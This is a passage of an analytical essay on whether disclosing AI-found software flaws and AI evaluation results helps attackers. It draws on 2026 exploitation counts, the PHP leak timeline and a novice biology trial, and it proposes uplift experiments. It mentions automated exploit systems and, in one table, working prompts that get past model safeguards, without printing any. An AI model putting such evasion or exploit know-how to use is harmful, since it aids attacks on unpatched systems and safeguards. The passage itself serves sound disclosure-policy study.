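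More attacks don't always mean more harm. The later counts consist of attacks that antivirus software recognised, and it presumably stopped many of them. A single unnoticed break-in during the 312 days of secrecy may have done more harm than thousands of blocked attempts.

### Google's counts for 2026

Newer figures make it possible to separate attacks on zero-days from attacks on n-days, which are flaws that already have a patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only zero-days that attackers exploited before the patch came out.

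Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports 141 exploited flaws recorded in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from about 11. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. If the totals include zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 3 a month to about 7.

August 2026 had 22 zero-days, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, which covers the threat report Google released on November 17. The other seven months therefore averaged between 9 and 10, not much above the 2025 level. August may be the start of a change or just a bad month.

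Attacks on flaws that other people had already made public grew faster. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements. But the number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled between January and August. With twice as many to choose from, attackers would probably exploit more of them even if they had learned nothing new.

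These counts can't show how much a finder's explanation helps attackers, because someone attacking an n-day may have worked from the patch alone. Google found one system that works from patches without a human approving the steps. It ran day and night, compared website software before and after each fix, wrote an attack, and launched it at sites that had not updated. An attacker who has such a system gains little from a detailed write-up.

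Other attackers gain more than they used to. The FBI warned in November about ARTEX, a free hacking kit that connects to commercial AI models and lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns. The lower edge of Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone has moved down, because people who couldn't have applied a published flaw now can. The upper edge may be moving too. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reported the first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped develop. If both edges keep moving down, publication will add less for skilled attackers and more for unskilled ones.

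Some attackers act within days of a flaw's publication, as two cases from 2026 show. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script gave full control of a machine running nearly any version of Linux released since 2017. The Decoder reported that Iranian attackers were using the flaw to hijack servers within days. The other flaw, which an AI agent found in remote-access software from BeyondTrust, drew one group of attackers within four days of disclosure and five more within seven.

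One group might already have known about the BeyondTrust flaw, but six groups using it in one week is hard to explain unless most of them had read the same announcement or studied the same patch. The evidence is weaker for Copy Fail. Nobody seems to have noticed earlier attacks, but most of the early attacks in the Symantec records had gone unnoticed too.

Both flaws were unusually attractive to attackers. Google saw attackers exploit about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so publishing a typical flaw gives attackers almost nothing they want.

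### The PHP leak

Details of two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, became public piece by piece in October 2026. The flaws let an attacker take over a server without logging in. The security company Calif reported the first working attack to PHP's developers on August 11. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and another security company, Wiz, reported a different attack route on August 24, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. The developers planned to release the fix on October 22.

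The table combines the PHP Foundation's timeline, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with the attacks that Amazon and the internet company Cloudflare observed. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes both companies. Times are in UTC, and a dash means nothing is on record.

| Time | What became public | Attacks seen |
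|---|---|---|
| October 17 | – | One attempt, on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers, without technical details | – |
| October 20, about 20:00 | A video of the attack working, posted by Calif by mistake | – |
| October 21, about 02:00 | The earliest of several pieces of attack code that Amazon found that day | – |
| October 21, 07:41 | Fixed software, released over six hours early by the company Chainguard | Thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement |
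| October 21, 14:00 | The official announcement and patch, a day ahead of plan | Tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes, then hundreds of thousands within two hours |

At least three honest parties knew about the problem by late August, yet the first sign of an attacker came 67 days after Calif's report. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker got the information. Decoys catch only some attacks, but the embargo seems to have kept most attackers out for two months, which is better than people with the most pessimistic views of rediscovery would expect.

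According to Cloudflare's figures, the hourly rate of attempts rose at least thirteenfold at the announcement. The patch came out at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the announcement's text and how much from the patch's code. Cloudflare could also count only the attempts it recognised. Its protective rules went live about nine hours before the announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, so it may have missed earlier attempts. The first attack code appeared more than five hours before Chainguard's early release, so that release can't explain it. The video is a more likely source of help, and the PHP Foundation thinks copies of it spurred people to work out the attack.

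ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported that about three weeks after the patch, millions of attempts had led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The attack was harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration. Based on what is known so far, judging the leak by the number of attempts would greatly overestimate the damage. Much of the visible disruption came from precautions. Britain took 32 government services offline, and the St. Louis Federal Reserve shut down its public data site.

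Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that their developers no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. Publication will keep helping attackers against those machines for years.

### Headlines, methods and working tools

The PHP information leaked roughly in order of increasing usefulness to an attacker: first a headline, then a demonstration that the attack worked, then code. Each of the five kinds of AI result can be divided in a similar way.

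| Result | Headline or score | Method | Working artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in other people's software | The product has a critical flaw | What causes the flaw | Attack code |
| Way past a model's safeguards | How often the safeguards fail | The general technique | Prompts that work |
| Capability measurement | The model's score | How testers got the best performance | The software they built around the model |
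| Dangerous-capability test | The topic of the test | The type of task | Questions and answers |
| Safety method attackers can use | The share of evasions the screen catches | How the screen decides | Examples that get past it |

A working artefact helps the most people because it demands the least skill. A method mainly helps people who could almost have found it themselves. AI has narrowed this difference, since a model can turn some methods into tools, but it hasn't removed it. In the days after the PHP patch, people posted hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work, most of them probably written with AI. These people had the patch and the public explanations, and many presumably wanted a working attack, but they couldn't produce one. Code that had already passed a test would have helped them much more.

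A score is the least useful to an attacker, but it still has some value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the danger that drawing attention to something will lead people to it, even if the facts are already available. The first PHP leak created this hazard. A consultant posted the flaws' reference numbers on the forum Hacker News because he wanted other administrators to be ready for an urgent update, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. He said his contact had told him there was no embargo. From his post and similar leaks, attackers could learn which product to examine and that the effort would be worthwhile.

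There is no proof that anyone found the flaws from that hint alone, and the video followed within five hours. But the hint was more useful to an attacker than it would have been a few years earlier. PHP's developers noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024 but set it aside because they knew of no way to exploit it. Wiz's researchers said that AI models had since made the attack much easier to build, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). It is now practical for an attacker with such a model to search for flaws in whatever area a headline mentions.

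A headline influences attackers more when there are fewer similar headlines. Organisations disclosed 10,740 software flaws in August 2026, so one more notice about an ordinary product will hardly change anyone's plans. Reports that a particular model is good at a dangerous biological task are much rarer, so each one could attract more interest. The risk is greatest when the report names an open-weight model, because the developer can't restrict access in response, and smallest when everyone would have tried the model anyway, as with a famous chatbot.

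This is a good reason to think about what a headline names, but a weak one for withholding the score.

### What the novice trial measured

For biology, the best experimental evidence concerns access to models. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The groups were about equal in size, and 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (five people).

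So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a quarter of the time. A later analysis combined results from the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but its uncertainty range included the possibility of no effect.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show what a reader gains from a published evaluation, because both groups could read whatever was online and the trial didn't vary what researchers had published. At most, it sets a rough limit, because if using a model helps a novice little, reading the model's score should help even less. That limit wouldn't apply to an expert, a model a year newer, or a report explaining how to get far better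 help from the model.

### An experiment that would measure it

To measure the uplift from a published evaluation, researchers would have to vary only what is published. They could give every participant internet access and the same AI models, then randomly assign participants to four groups. The first group would get no report, and the second a report with only the models' scores. The third would also get the testers' methods, and the fourth the working prompts and tools as well. The tasks could be breaking into obsolete software on isolated computers, or harmless laboratory work that requires skills similar to an attacker's.

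The researchers would record who succeeded, how long it took and which model each person tried first. If people with the scores went straight to the most capable model while those without them spent days on weaker ones, the days saved would measure the attention hazard. Participants should range from novices to professionals, since Shevlane and Dafoe predict that people of intermediate skill will gain most.

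The number of participants needed depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are. If 5% of people succeed without a report and 10% succeed with the full report, the researchers need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tasks are easier, so that 40% succeed without a report and 60% succeed with the full report, about 95 people per group are enough.

Experimenting on real disclosures would be much harder. Project Zero could randomly choose whether to publish its explanation of each flaw with the patch or a month later. But if only one flaw in 431 is attacked, detecting even a doubling of that rate would take about 10,000 flaws in each group. Tests with AI agents as the attackers would be cheaper, and more realistic than they once were. Researchers could run an agent thousands of times on the same unpatched program, giving it just a headline in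 some runs and the patch or a full explanation in others. The flaw would have to be newer than the agent's training data, or the agent might already have read about it.

Any of these experiments should also give the same documents to people defending the same systems. A report that makes attackers 20% faster may still be worth publishing at once if it makes defenders twice as fast.
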